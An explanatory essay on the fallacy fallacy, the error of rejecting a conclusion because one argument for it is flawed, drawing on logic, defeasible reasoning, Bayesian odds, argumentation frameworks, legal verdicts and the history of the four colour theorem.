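# The fallacy fallacy: rejecting a conclusion because one argument for it is flawed

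## What the fallacy fallacy is

The fallacy fallacy is the mistake of concluding that a claim is false because someone has argued for it badly. Suppose a student writes that all mammals breathe air and whales breathe air, so whales are mammals. A classmate points out that this reasoning doesn't work, because lizards also breathe air and are not mammals. The classmate is right about the reasoning, but wrong to conclude from it that whales are not mammals. Zoologists classify whales as mammals on grounds that neither student discussed, such as the fact that whales suckle their young. Fallacy Files' *Fallacy Fallacy*, an entry in an online catalogue of reasoning errors, lists two other names for the mistake, *argumentum ad logicam* and the fallacist's fallacy.

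A few terms from logic help to say exactly what went wrong. *MAFALDA* (2023), a benchmark for testing how well software detects fallacies, takes its definition of an *argument* from the textbook tradition: one assertion, the *conclusion*, together with one or more others, the *premises*, which the arguer intends to establish the conclusion's truth. Speakers often leave a part unstated. "Socrates is mortal because he is human" omits the premise that all humans are mortal. An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, and *sound* if it is valid and its premises are in fact true. Validity therefore concerns only the link between premises and conclusion. Both valid and invalid arguments can end in a truth or in a falsehood:

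| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | All mammals breathe air; whales are mammals; so whales breathe air. | All fish have gills; whales are fish; so whales have gills. |
| **Invalid** | All mammals breathe air; whales breathe air; so whales are mammals. | All mammals breathe air; lizards breathe air; so lizards are mammals. |

The two invalid arguments have the same form and true premises, but one conclusion is true and the other is false. The valid argument about gills reaches a false conclusion because whales are not fish. But a false premise does not make a conclusion false either. "All fish are warm-blooded; whales are fish; so whales are warm-blooded" is valid and has a true conclusion, though both premises are false. An argument establishes its conclusion only if it is valid and all its premises are true; otherwise, it leaves open whether the conclusion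 is true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* uses a working definition of a *fallacy* as an argument that seems better than it is. A *formal* fallacy has a recognisable invalid form. The student's argument about whales is a formal fallacy called the "undistributed middle". *Informal* fallacies may also be invalid, but their weakness is easier to see by examining their words and context than by putting them into symbols. The encyclopedia's example of equivocation, an informal fallacy, equates death with happiness because each is the "end" of life, although "end" means finish in the first case and purpose in the second.

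Writers disagree about what counts as a fallacy. Fallacy Files reserves the word for mistakes in reasoning common enough to have a name, and classes rejecting a conclusion over any other kind of bad argument as the broader "bad reasons fallacy". *MAFALDA* counts every argument that is not valid as a fallacy. Under that definition, biologists committed a fallacy when they observed a number of warm-blooded mammals and inferred that all mammals are warm-blooded, though the philosopher John Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, gives this as an example of reasoning that justifies its conclusion. Anyone who combined *MAFALDA*'s definition with the fallacy fallacy would have to deny most of what empirical science has found. With a narrower definition they would have to deny less, but inferring that a conclusion is false because an argument for it is fallacious would be just as bad.

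### The form of the error

Fallacy Files sets the error out in two lines: argument A for conclusion C is fallacious; therefore C is false. Nothing yet connects the two. The obvious premise to supply comes from the definition of soundness:

1. If argument A is sound, its conclusion C is true.
2. A is not sound.
3. So C is false.

Line 1 is true by definition. Line 2 is true whenever the critic has found a false premise or an invalid step. (It can be false if the argument begs the question, which means assuming what it sets out to prove. "Whales are mammals, so whales are mammals" is sound but gives nobody a reason to believe its conclusion.) Line 3 does not follow from lines 1 and 2. The pattern "if S, then C; not S; so not C" is a formal fallacy called *denying the antecedent*, where the antecedent is the "if" part of the conditional. The classmate's reply therefore commits a formal fallacy,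 as the student's argument did. "If it has rained, the street is wet; it has not rained; so the street is dry" has the same form, and it fails when a burst water main has wet the street. In the whale case, S is false and C is true, so lines 1 and 2 are true and line 3 is false.

The inference would be valid if line 1 were reversed to read "if C is true, then A is sound". But then whales could be mammals only if this particular student had argued well. Mathematics offers another example in Fermat's last theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Fallacy Files recounts that the theorem took more than three centuries to prove, and that the many invalid proofs along the way included Andrew Wiles's own first attempt. A reader who had declared the theorem false after each failure would have been wrong every time. Fallacy Files does allow a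 provisional rejection where a claim is improbable, all the common arguments for it are fallacious and its proponents carry the burden of proof. In that case, the reasons for rejecting the claim are its improbability and the missing evidence, rather than the failure of one argument.

Aoyagi Aichou, a correspondent of the site, asked about a related error: claiming that an argument cannot be fallacious because its conclusion is true. The rule behind the fallacy fallacy is "if an argument is fallacious, its conclusion is false". Its contrapositive is "if the conclusion is true, the argument is not fallacious". A teacher who followed the second rule would give the student full marks for reasoning simply because whales are mammals. Since the two rules are logically equivalent, a single invalid argument with a true conclusion refutes both.

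### Two meanings of one name

Some writers use "fallacy fallacy" for a different error. The philosopher Andrew Aberdein, in *The Fallacy Fallacy*, sorts the published definitions into two groups. In the first, William Lycan (1996) uses the term for calling a view one disagrees with fallacious without showing any error of reasoning in it, and Brian Hedden, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, defines it as "thinking that something is a fallacy when it isn't". In the second, Christian Cotton and Scott Aikin use it for rejecting a conclusion because the argument for it contains a fallacy. Cotton's short 2019 chapter seems to Aberdein to be the first stand-alone treatment of the subject. A clearer name for the mistake Lycan and Hedden describe is *misdiagnosed fallacy*, with "fallacy fallacy" kept for the one Cotton and Aikin describe.

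Even Lycan's and Hedden's definitions differ slightly. Lycan faults a critic who alleges a fallacy without supporting the charge, even if the charge is true, while Hedden faults the critic only if the charge is wrong. Aberdein treats both definitions as warnings against false alarms. Teachers of fallacy theory mostly worry about the opposite failure, letting bad arguments pass, and a student trained only against that failure may overcorrect. Aikin goes further and attributes the rejection of conclusions to the teaching itself.

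Hedden's own example shows the difference between the meanings. People who know that something happened tend to see stronger support for it in the earlier evidence than people who do not know. For instance, a juror who has heard that a train derailed rates the derailment as more foreseeable than one who has not. Psychologists call this hindsight bias and almost universally regard it as irrational. Hedden thinks it is often rational. He argues that evidence points towards truths more often than away from them, so the juror can infer from the derailment something about what the railway's staff could see, much of which no courtroom briefing conveys. People can also misjudge how strongly evidence supports a claim, even when they have all of it. If the claim turns out to be true, that is some reason to think they judged the support too low. Hedden does not defend every case, since people can shift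 their estimates further than the outcome warrants, or shift them for comfort. If he is right, psychologists have mistaken a good deal of sensible reasoning for irrationality, but they have not committed Cotton's error. The two sides disagree about whether the juror reasons badly, and neither has inferred that a conclusion is false because an argument for it failed.

### Undercutting and rebutting

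Pollock studied *defeasible* reasoning, in which the premises make a conclusion reasonable without guaranteeing it, so new information can require the reasoner to give it up. He called such information a defeater and distinguished two kinds. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion, but it gives no reason to think the conclusion is false.

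In Pollock's example, someone who has seen many swans, all white, infers that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, then reports that not all swans are white. People in Herbert's position are usually right about birds, so his report is a rebutting defeater for the generalisation. Then Simon, whom this person trusts, warns that Herbert is incompetent. The warning undercuts the inference from Herbert's report by removing the reason for relying on him, but it is no evidence about the colour of swans and gives no reason to think that what he said is false. Pollock adds that an incompetent Herbert might still be right by accident. Herbert's report is in fact true, since there are black swans in Australia.

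Once Simon has spoken, Pollock's rules restore the original conclusion, and the listener may again believe that all swans are white. The listener's reason for rejecting Herbert's claim is the long run of white swans seen before Herbert spoke, so the example doesn't show that discrediting an argument refutes its conclusion. Without those observations, Simon's warning would leave the listener where they were before Herbert spoke, with no reason to believe either answer.

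Aberdein uses the distinction to locate the fault in the fallacy fallacy. He adapts a scheme that John Woods drew up for *ad hominem* arguments, which attack the arguer:

1. A critic diagnoses a fallacy in an opponent's argument.
2. She concludes that the adequacy of the opponent's case is in doubt.
3. She concludes that there is reason to think the opponent's position false.

Doubting the case for a position is an undercutting objection, while claiming that the position is false is a rebutting one. If the critic has correctly diagnosed a fallacy, doubting the case is ordinary competent criticism. If not, the critic's mistake is misdiagnosis. The fallacy fallacy is the further step from doubt to denial, which is unwarranted whether or not the diagnosis is correct, because it treats a weakness in the reasoning as evidence about the subject under discussion. In the whale dispute, the classmate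 was entitled to doubt the argument, but to deny its conclusion she would have needed some fact about whales, for example that they lay eggs.

Each kind of objection can occur without the other. An inference may be open to undercutting while its conclusion holds for other reasons. A traveller who brings home a black swan rebuts the generalisation without finding any fault in how people arrived at it. (Showing that a premise is false attacks neither the link nor the conclusion directly, but as the warm-blooded whales showed, it leaves the conclusion open too.)

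Anyone who judges an argument has two verdicts to reach. The *argument verdict* is on whether the argument supports its conclusion, and the *conclusion verdict* is on whether the conclusion is true, false or undetermined. An undercutting objection by itself bears only on the argument verdict, and Aberdein even holds that showing a conclusion to be false is no part of appraising an inference. To reach the conclusion verdict, the judge has to consider any other arguments and evidence. In Pollock's system, a conclusion that someone has argued for stands if at least one undefeated argument supports it, however many others have been defeated. An undefeated argument that does not rely on the faulty premise or step gives the conclusion *independent support*.

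Sometimes the only reasonable verdict on a claim is "undetermined." Pollock imagines two reliable people coming into a windowless room. Jones says it is raining outside, and Smith says it is not. Each report rebuts the other, so Pollock thinks a listener with no other evidence should believe neither.

### Schopenhauer's trick and Fischer's list

The error is much older than its name. In *The Essays of Arthur Schopenhauer* (translated by T. Bailey Saunders, 1896; Project Gutenberg, 2004), Schopenhauer gives ironic advice on winning disputes whether or not one is right. The thirty-seventh of his thirty-eight stratagems applies when an opponent is right but has chosen a faulty proof. The debater refutes the proof, then claims to have refuted the whole position. The trick succeeds if neither the opponent nor the bystanders think of a better proof. Schopenhauer thinks it works easily against someone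 who defends God's existence with the ontological argument, which tries to derive that existence from the concept of God alone. He adds that bad advocates lose good cases in the same way, by resting them on an authority that does not fit.

He describes the trick as passing off an argument *ad hominem* as one *ad rem*. Aberdein explains that *ad hominem* here means an argument based on an opponent's own statements and admissions, not on their character. An argument *ad rem* shows that a claim does not agree with the nature of things. Refuting an opponent's proof is *ad hominem* in this sense, but the trickster presents it as if it showed the claim itself to be false.

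Schopenhauer also observed that someone whose proof has failed may still be right and may think of a better argument later. Disputants therefore make it a rule to hold their ground and attack even counter-arguments that look true and forcible, hoping that a better argument will occur to them. They are correct that a refuted proof leaves the claim open, but a speaker who keeps treating the claim as established makes the opposite error, accepting a conclusion in spite of its failed argument.

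The historian David Hackett Fischer gave the problem a name in 1970, near the end of *Historians' Fallacies*. By "the fallacist's fallacy" he meant any of five propositions, all of which he thought profoundly wrong. In paraphrase:

1. An argument with a structural fallacy in one respect is structurally false in all respects.
2. An argument that is structurally false, in part or altogether, has a false conclusion.
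3. A fallacy in an argument is an outward sign that its author is depraved.
4. Sound thinking is merely thinking without fallacies.
5. Fallacies exist independently of particular purposes and assumptions.

Only the proposition about false conclusions is the fallacy fallacy in Cotton's sense, so Fallacy Files describes Fischer's notion as much broader. The list omits misdiagnosis because Fischer always starts from an argument that actually contains a fault. His warning about structure matters for long arguments, where one part may be bad and the others still hold. The fourth proposition overlooks everything in good reasoning except avoiding named errors ("sound" has its everyday sense there, not the logician's). The fifth draws on an example from Aristotle, whose fallacy of accident makes sense only to someone who accepts his distinction between essential and accidental properties.

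Aberdein spends longest on depravity, where he separates two claims. He accepts that a fallacy may be some evidence, however weak, of a person's habits as an arguer, but says it is straightforwardly false that it reveals a moral vice. He then sketches how the mistake could spread from one topic to another. During a disagreement, one person finds fallacies in her opponent's arguments, infers that he has a bad character, and turns hostile. Later she learns his opinion on an unrelated question, on which she has no strong feelings or even agrees with him. She reasons that because his character is bad, his arguments on this question must be fallacious too, so he must be wrong, and she takes the opposite view. In this last step she commits the fallacy fallacy without having examined the argument she is rejecting. Aberdein offers this process as one possible contributor to political polarisation.

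## Working out what a flaw leaves of the case for a conclusion

A judge who has found a flaw in an argument still has to reach the conclusion verdict. That means working out how much of the case depended on the flawed part and what the rest is worth. The work goes in five steps:

1. Locate the flaw, by naming the premise or step that is wrong.
2. Say what it breaks: a premise, an inference, or the argument's relevance to the question.
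3. Find everything else in the case that depends on the same point.
4. Remove what falls.
5. Assess what remains, including what was known about the conclusion before anyone argued for it.

Suppose a village wants to know whether its well contains lead. A resident dips a test strip into a bottle of water labelled as coming from the well, and the strip changes colour. A laboratory tests water from the same bottle and reports lead. The village now has two arguments that the well contains lead. Then somebody notices that the strip was out of date.

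Fallacy Files' *Bad Reasons Fallacy* gives two main ways for an argument to be bad: one of the reasons is false, or the reasons don't support the conclusion strongly enough. The strip argument could fail in either way. The strip may never have changed colour and the resident misread it in poor light, which would make the premise false. Or it may have changed colour only because it was out of date, as such strips do in any water, so the premise would be true but the inference bad. An argument can also be irrelevant. A laboratory report of iron might be accurate and well supported, but it would not answer a question about lead. An irrelevant argument never supported the conclusion, so the judge has nothing to subtract from the case unless somebody had counted it as support.

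### Finding what else depends on the flaw

The expiry date affects only the strip argument, but a mistake about where the water in the bottle came from would affect both arguments. Prakken (2025), in *Computational Argumentation*, a course reader from Utrecht University, states that an argument is justified only if all its subarguments are. Both arguments rely on the subargument that the label names this well, so the water came from this well. If the water came from somewhere else, both arguments fail, even if the strip and the laboratory worked.

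The number of arguments for a claim is therefore a poor guide to how much support it has. Ten newspaper reports that all quote the same witness look like ten arguments, but they all fail if the witness was mistaken. Two arguments can also look alike without sharing a flaw. If two laboratories use the same method on separate bottles, a mislabelled bottle at one gives no reason to doubt the other's result. Anyone judging the claim has to trace each argument's premises to their sources to find out whether a flaw in one argument affects the others.

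Computer scientists automated this bookkeeping in the 1970s. Doyle's *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (1977) describes algorithms that record a justification for each of a program's beliefs. The program can use these records to trace each belief to the assumptions that support it, so when it retracts an assumption, it can update the beliefs that relied on it without starting again. A village clerk could do the same on paper by writing "relies on the bottle label" beside each test result.

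Temple University's *Problem Solving and Truth Maintenance Systems*, an introduction to such programs, sorts sentences into "in" and "out". A sentence is out if it is false, assumed false, or labelled "don't-care". Someone who read "out" as "false" would therefore commit the fallacy fallacy whenever a sentence lost its justification and nothing else was known about it.

Before discarding everything that relied on a statement whose supporting argument has failed, the judge should check whether the statement has other support. Suppose the label on the bottle is illegible, but the resident has a photograph of herself filling that bottle at the well. The argument from the label fails, but the photograph still supports the statement that the water came from this well, so both test results still count as evidence.

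### The remaining case in odds

Odds show how large the loss is. Odds of 36 to 1 on a claim correspond to a probability of 36/37, or 97%. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is the probability of getting that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after two independent pieces of evidence are

odds after = odds before × first ratio × second ratio.

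The *prior odds* are the odds before the evidence. Suppose, with invented figures throughout, that the village initially thinks its well is as likely to contain lead as not, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. Strips in good condition change colour for 80% of wells with lead and 20% of wells without it, which gives a ratio of 4. The laboratory reports lead for 90% of wells with lead and 10% of wells without it, which gives a ratio of 9. After both results, the odds are 1 × 4 × 9, or 36 to 1.

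Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the tests err independently. Among wells with lead, the chance that one test misses it must be the same whether or not the other test does, and the same must hold for false alarms among wells without lead. The results will still tend to agree, because both tests respond to lead.

| What the village finds out | Strip ratio | Laboratory ratio | Odds of lead | Probability |
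|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is wrong | 4 | 9 | 36 to 1 | 97% |
| Strips from this batch change colour in any water | 1 | 9 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Two strips in three in the batch respond at random | 1.5 | 9 | 13.5 to 1 | 93% |
| The strip never changed colour | 1/4 | 9 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| The bottle came from another well | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

If the strips change colour in any water, the colour is equally probable with or without lead, so its ratio is 1 and the odds fall from 36:1 to 9:1. The critic's discovery should therefore make the village less confident, but only down to the level where the laboratory result alone would have put it. For the odds to fall below even, the strip's ratio would have to be less than 1/9, meaning that strips change colour over nine times as often in clean water as in water with lead, and an expiry date gives no reason to believe that.

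Many flaws weaken an argument without destroying it. Suppose two strips in three have degraded and now change colour half the time whatever is in the water, while the third still works. A strip from this batch will change colour for 60% of wells with lead and 40% of wells without it, so the ratio is 1.5 and the odds are 13.5 to 1. Someone who treated every flaw as fatal would ignore this remaining support. That would make little difference here because the laboratory result is strong, but it could change the conclusion if there were several weakened arguments and no strong one.

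The case where the strip never changed colour is different, and it complicates the usual advice that a false premise leaves the conclusion open. A colour change would have been evidence for lead, so the absence of one is evidence against it. A strip in good condition stays unchanged for 20% of wells with lead and 80% of wells without it, a ratio of 1/4. Together with the laboratory result, this gives odds of 2.25 to 1 for lead, well below the 9 to 1 that would follow if the strip were useless. Without the laboratory test, the odds would be 1 to 4, and the village would have some reason to think its well clean because the strip stayed unchanged, not because the resident misread it. So when a premise fails, it matters whether it is false or only unsupported, because its falsity may itself be evidence about the conclusion.

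If the bottle came from another well, both ratios become 1 and the village is back at even odds. But suppose the village only suspects a mix-up, with an even chance that the bottle came from a second well, which was as likely as not to contain lead. The probability that the village's own well contains lead is then the average of 97% and 50%, or about 74%, which is odds of 2.8 to 1. A judge who discounted each test separately for the possible mix-up would get ratios of about 1.9 and 2.3, multiply them, and arrive at 4.3 to 1, or 81%. That overstates the case because it treats the mix-up as two separate risks, when the bottle was either right for both tests or wrong for both.

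Suppose a neighbour says that somebody deliberately poisoned the well, and the village puts the prior odds of this at 1 to 99. His only argument is that he saw a stranger there at night, but he was looking at a different well. The sighting is worthless as evidence, so the odds are still 1 to 99. The village should disbelieve him because the claim was improbable to begin with. If the prior odds had been even, the same mistake would have left them even.

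Discovering the mistake can still change what the village should believe. If the sighting had a likelihood ratio of 198, the village would have put the odds at 2 to 1 before learning of the mistake, and would have been right to go from belief to disbelief afterwards. The discovery would only have removed the evidence that outweighed the prior, though an onlooker might think it had refuted the claim. With a ratio of 9, the odds would never have risen above 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%, and the village would have been right to disbelieve the neighbour even before anyone found the mistake.

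Newspaper readers don't have likelihood ratios for the arguments they read, but much of this does not depend on exact figures. If the prior odds are even, one independent argument for the claim survives, and nothing counts against the claim, it is still more likely than not. How much more likely does depend on the figures, and rough estimates are at least better than treating an argument as worth either everything or nothing.

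### The same case as a graph of arguments

There is also a method that needs no numbers. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, defined an *argumentation framework* as a set of arguments together with a relation that records which of them attack which. He left out the internal structure of arguments, so anyone who applies the framework has to note separately what each argument concludes. Three definitions do most of the work:

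- An argument A is *acceptable* with respect to a set S of arguments if S contains an attacker of every argument that attacks A.
- F(S) is the set of all arguments that are acceptable with respect to S.
- The *grounded extension* is the smallest set S for which F(S) = S.

With a finite number of arguments, one can find the grounded extension by starting with the empty set and applying F until nothing changes. The first round adds every argument that has no attackers. Each later round adds the arguments defended by those already in the set. Prakken calls the members of the grounded extension *justified*. An argument is *overruled* if a justified argument defeats it, and *defensible* if it is neither justified nor overruled.

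In the village there are three arguments:

- *Strip*: the strip changed colour, so the well contains lead.
- *Lab*: the laboratory reported lead, so the well contains lead.
- *Expiry*: the strips were out of date, so their colour is no guide to what is in the water.

*Expiry* attacks *Strip*, and there are no other attacks. So F(∅) = {*Lab*, *Expiry*}, and applying F again adds nothing. *Strip* is not justified, but *Lab* still gives the village a justified argument that the well contains lead. The village has no justified argument that the well is free of lead, because *Expiry* only undercuts *Strip* and neither of the other two arguments has that conclusion.

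If *Expiry* is replaced with *Bottle*, the argument that the water came from another well, then *Bottle* attacks both *Strip* and *Lab*, so the grounded extension is {*Bottle*}. Neither answer about lead has a justified argument, and the conclusion verdict is "undetermined", which corresponds to the even odds in the numerical version.

An argument that has dropped out can also come back. If the shop shows that the strips were in date and the resident had misread the packet, this new argument, *Receipt*, attacks *Expiry*. The first round then gives {*Lab*, *Receipt*}, and the second adds *Strip*, because *Receipt* has defeated *Strip*'s only attacker. Prakken calls this *reinstatement*. A critic who had recorded *Strip* as refuted, without noting that *Expiry* overruled it, would have no way of knowing that it should return.

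The poisoning claim needs more care, because a graph of this kind has no place for a prior. Someone has to enter it as an argument:

- *Sighting*: the neighbour saw a stranger at the well, so somebody poisoned it.
- *Rarity*: claims like this one are right about once in a hundred times, so nobody poisoned it.
- *Mistake*: the neighbour was looking at a different well, so his sighting is no evidence about this one.

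*Sighting* and *Rarity* attack each other, and *Mistake* attacks *Sighting*. The first round gives {*Mistake*} and the second adds *Rarity*, so *Rarity* justifies the village in accepting that nobody poisoned the well. Without *Rarity*, the grounded extension would be just {*Mistake*}, and the village would have no justified argument for either answer.

None of this establishes what is in the water. Prakken stresses that these definitions concern whether one is justified in accepting a statement as true, not whether it is true.

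Two of Prakken's examples show where a judge can go wrong even when the graph is drawn correctly. The first builds on Dung's example of Richard Nixon, who was a Republican, which suggests that he was not a pacifist, and a Quaker, which suggests that he was. The two arguments attack each other, so the grounded extension is empty and a sceptical reasoner accepts neither. Prakken adds Dixon, also a Republican and a Quaker, who lives in Chicago. Living in Chicago is supposed to be a reason to think that he has a gun, while being a Quaker, and so a pacifist, is a reason to think that he doesn't. The Quaker argument is not justified, because the Republican argument attacks it. But it isn't overruled either, and it still prevents anyone from being justified in concluding that Dixon has a gun. A judge should delete only overruled arguments at step 4, and one who deleted the Quaker argument would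 conclude too easily that Dixon has a gun.

The second example concerns Brigt Rykkje. One argument is that he was born in Holland, so he is Dutch, so he likes ice skating. The other is that he has a Norwegian name, so he is Norwegian, so he likes ice skating. The arguments about his nationality attack each other, so the grounded extension contains neither of them, and neither route to the conclusion is justified. But he likes skating as long as one of the two nationalities is right. Dung's *preferred extensions* can capture this. A preferred extension is a largest possible set of arguments that do not attack each other and that together defend every member. Here there are two, one for each nationality, and both contain an argument that Rykkje likes skating. Prakken says that the conclusion is justified in a different sense from one that rests on a justified argument, and does not declare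 either method the right one. A judge who goes through the arguments one at a time and rejects each can therefore miss support that they provide together.

The graph cannot show a partly weakened argument. If the strip's likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 1.5, no arrow can represent the change, because *Expiry* either overrules *Strip* or it doesn't. Prakken partly addresses this by distinguishing an attack from a *defeat*, which is an attack by an argument no weaker than its target, but someone still has to decide which argument is weaker. Graphs are better for tracking what depends on what, and odds are better when an argument's remaining strength matters.

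### Faults that do bear on the conclusion

Sometimes a fault in an argument does settle whether its conclusion is true, or at least what a judge should do about it. This always depends on an additional fact, which the judge should be able to name.

**The conclusion entails the premise that turned out false.** An inspector reports that five of a district's twelve wells are clean and infers that all twelve are. If one of those five contains lead, the conclusion is false too, because all twelve can't be clean unless those five are. As with the strip that never changed colour, the flaw is evidence against the conclusion, but here the evidence is decisive. The same holds for any inference from some members of a group to all of them, such as inferring from many white swans that all swans are white. But the premise must be false, not just unsupported. If the inspector had only skipped one of the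 five wells and guessed its result, no one would know yet whether all twelve were clean.

**A flaw in a proof refutes the claim that the proof works.** The flaw in Wiles's first proof of Fermat's last theorem left open whether the theorem was true, but it refuted the claim that his manuscript proved it. People easily confuse these two questions, because "he has proved the theorem" asserts both that the theorem is true and that his proof works. Examiners often have to judge only whether a proof works, for instance when an exam question asks students to prove a known result.

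**The answer was computed from the wrong value.** A technician finds 30 micrograms of lead in a bottle that she takes to hold 2 litres, and reports 15 micrograms per litre. The bottle actually held 1.5 litres, so the correct figure is 20. Here we can infer from the mistake alone that her answer is wrong, because a different volume always gives a different concentration when the amount of lead is fixed. We can't infer this if the mistake might leave the answer unchanged. If the question is only whether the concentration is above a limit of 10, the answer is yes at both 15 and 20. It would have been no if the bottle had held 4 litres, since the concentration would then have been 7.5. Two mistakes can also cancel out. A technician who recorded twice the real volume and twice the real amount of lead would report the right concentration. Redoing the calculation with the correct values shows whether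 the answer changes.

**A burden of proof sets the default.** In a criminal trial the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the defence does not have to prove innocence. Fallacy Files therefore argues that a jury should find the defendant not guilty if all the prosecution's arguments fail. If only one fails, the jury still has to consider the others. This is right about the verdict, but Fallacy Files also describes the jury as legitimately reasoning that a proposition is false, which an acquittal does not require. A jury should acquit even if the evidence makes guilt 70% probable.

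American law distinguishes between failing to prove a charge and disproving it. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Dowling v. United States* (1990), Reuben Dowling had been tried for robbing a bank in the Virgin Islands while wearing a ski mask and carrying a small pistol. A prosecution witness testified that Dowling, similarly masked and armed, had entered her home about two weeks after the robbery. A jury had already acquitted him of the charges arising from that incident, and he argued that the acquittal should keep her testimony out. The court disagreed, with three justices dissenting. To use the testimony, the government needed to show only that a jury could reasonably conclude that Dowling was the intruder, which is a lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The court quoted its earlier ruling that a gun owner's acquittal of unlicensed dealing did not prevent the government from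 seeking to confiscate his firearms in a civil action. The earlier ruling said that his acquittal "merely proves the existence of a reasonable doubt as to his guilt".

The court's second reason, which bears on the first step of the procedure, was that nobody knew which part of the prosecution's case the earlier jury had rejected. According to the prosecutor, Dowling had not disputed being in Henry's house but had claimed that there was no robbery because he and a companion had come to collect some money. The jury could have accepted that and still believed that he was the man in the mask. An acquittal means that the case as a whole fell short, but it doesn't show where the flaw was, so it is not safe to infer that any particular part was false.

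Scotland used to have a separate verdict that came closer to "undetermined". Scottish Business News' *Scotland's not proven verdict scrapped in landmark justice reform* explains that juries could choose between guilty, not guilty and not proven, and that the last two both acquitted the accused. Critics complained that the not proven verdict confused juries and denied victims closure. The Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict* set 1 January 2026 as the date from which no new criminal trial would offer it. Scottish juries now have to return "not guilty" whether they think the accused is innocent or are merely unconvinced of guilt. Two verdicts are enough for deciding whether to punish someone, but anyone who later wants to know what happened will need more than the verdict.

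It is disputable whether an advocate's use of a bad argument is itself evidence against the conclusion. The answer depends on whether one would have expected a better argument if the conclusion were true. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested this with 723 people in a game where a contestant with a known interest in the answer showed one of five hidden sticks as evidence about the sticks' average length. Among players who expected to see the strongest evidence first, a stick that only slightly favoured the contestant's side lowered belief in that side to an average of 34.7, with 50 as neutral. The other players' average was 50.1.

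## Cases in which a faulty argument had a well-supported conclusion

The village could weigh all its evidence at once because the example was invented. In real disputes, the best evidence for a conclusion may already exist when a critic finds the flaw in an argument for it, or may turn up a century later. People can judge a conclusion only by the evidence available at the time, so in each of these cases it matters when the flaw and the evidence were found.

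### The four colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie was colouring the counties on a map of England when he noticed that he needed only four colours to keep neighbouring counties different. He asked whether four would be enough for every map. Wilson (2016) recounts in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* that nobody made much progress on the question until 1879, when the barrister Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours were always enough.

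In *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem*, Sipka restates the proof as an induction. Four colours are clearly enough for a map with four or fewer countries. Suppose they are enough for every map of n countries, and take a map of n + 1. Kempe correctly showed that some country X in it has at most five neighbours. Remove X, colour the rest red, blue, green and yellow, and put X back. If its neighbours use only three colours, X can be given the fourth. Otherwise Kempe had to recolour part of the map to free a colour for X.

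The proof is correct for a country X whose four neighbours, A, B, C and D in order around it, are coloured red, blue, green and yellow. A's red-green region consists of A and every country that one can reach from it by crossing only red and green countries. If this region does not contain C, swapping red and green throughout it turns A green without giving any neighbouring countries the same colour, so X can be red. If the region does contain C, it forms a ring with X that separates B from D. Swapping blue and yellow in B's blue-yellow region then turns B yellow and leaves D unchanged, so X can be blue.

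When X has five neighbours, one colour appears twice among them. In the hardest case A is red, B blue, C yellow, D green and E blue, with A joined to C by a red-yellow region and to D by a red-green one. Kempe swapped blue and green in B's region and, at the same time, blue and yellow in E's. B turns green, E turns yellow, and blue seems to be free for X. Percy Heawood found the flaw in 1890, when he produced a map in which the two regions share a border, so that a green country on one side and a yellow country on the other both turn blue.

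Heawood claimed only that Kempe's proof failed unless somebody could modify it to cover a map like his. He described his aim as "rather destructive than constructive", as quoted in MacTutor's *The four colour theorem*, but he did not conclude that some map needs five colours. His own map can be coloured with four, and *Snarks from a Kaszonyi perspective* (2013) notes that it exposed a fatal flaw in the argument but was no counterexample to the theorem. Heawood also salvaged enough of the argument to prove that five colours always suffice. Kempe reported the error to the London Mathematical Society and said he could not correct it.

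In 1890 the available evidence left the four-colour claim undetermined. Peter Tait had published another proof in 1880, but it was also faulty. Nobody had found a map that needed five colours, or a general reason why one couldn't exist. Mathematicians continued to take both possibilities seriously. According to Wilson, E. F. Moore was still constructing awkward maps in the 1960s in the hope of finding one that needed five colours.

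According to MacTutor, mathematicians had proved the claim for maps of up to 25 countries by 1922, 35 by 1940 and 95 by 1976. Also in 1976, 86 years after Heawood's paper, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken gave the first correct proof of the whole theorem. They used 1,200 hours of computer time to check a long list of *configurations*, which are small groups of neighbouring countries. Every map must contain at least one configuration on the list, but none can occur in a smallest map that needs five colours, so no map needs five colours.

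Even this proof had errors. Brent (2021), in *Some instructive mathematical errors*, describes them as relatively minor and says that Appel and Haken corrected them in 1989. Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1996), in *A New Proof of the Four-Colour Theorem*, announced a simpler proof, which needed 633 configurations instead of 1,482. The worry remained that the programs might contain mistakes, which running them again would not reveal. Gonthier, in *Formal Proof*, describes addressing this by writing the entire proof, including the programs, in a form that a separate program could check. He finished in 2005.

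These proofs are only partly independent of Kempe's. Gonthier explains that the correct proof replaces the single five-sided country with larger configurations, for which Kempe's kind of argument is sound. Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues note in *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (2026) that every later correct proof has used Kempe's colour swaps, and they use them again in a faster method for colouring maps. Kempe's mistake was to make two swaps at once, so a critic who discarded everything in his paper would have lost the method that eventually worked.

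### Galileo and the tides

In his *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems* (1632), Galileo argued that the tides show that the Earth moves. The Earth spins daily and orbits the Sun yearly, and these two motions add together on one side of the globe and partly cancel on the other. Galileo reasoned that each sea therefore speeds up and slows down every day, which makes the water slosh in its basin, as PBS's *Galileo's Big Mistake* describes it. According to *Galileo's Tidal Theory*, he aimed to show that the Earth's motion alone produces the tides, which would establish that Copernicus was right.

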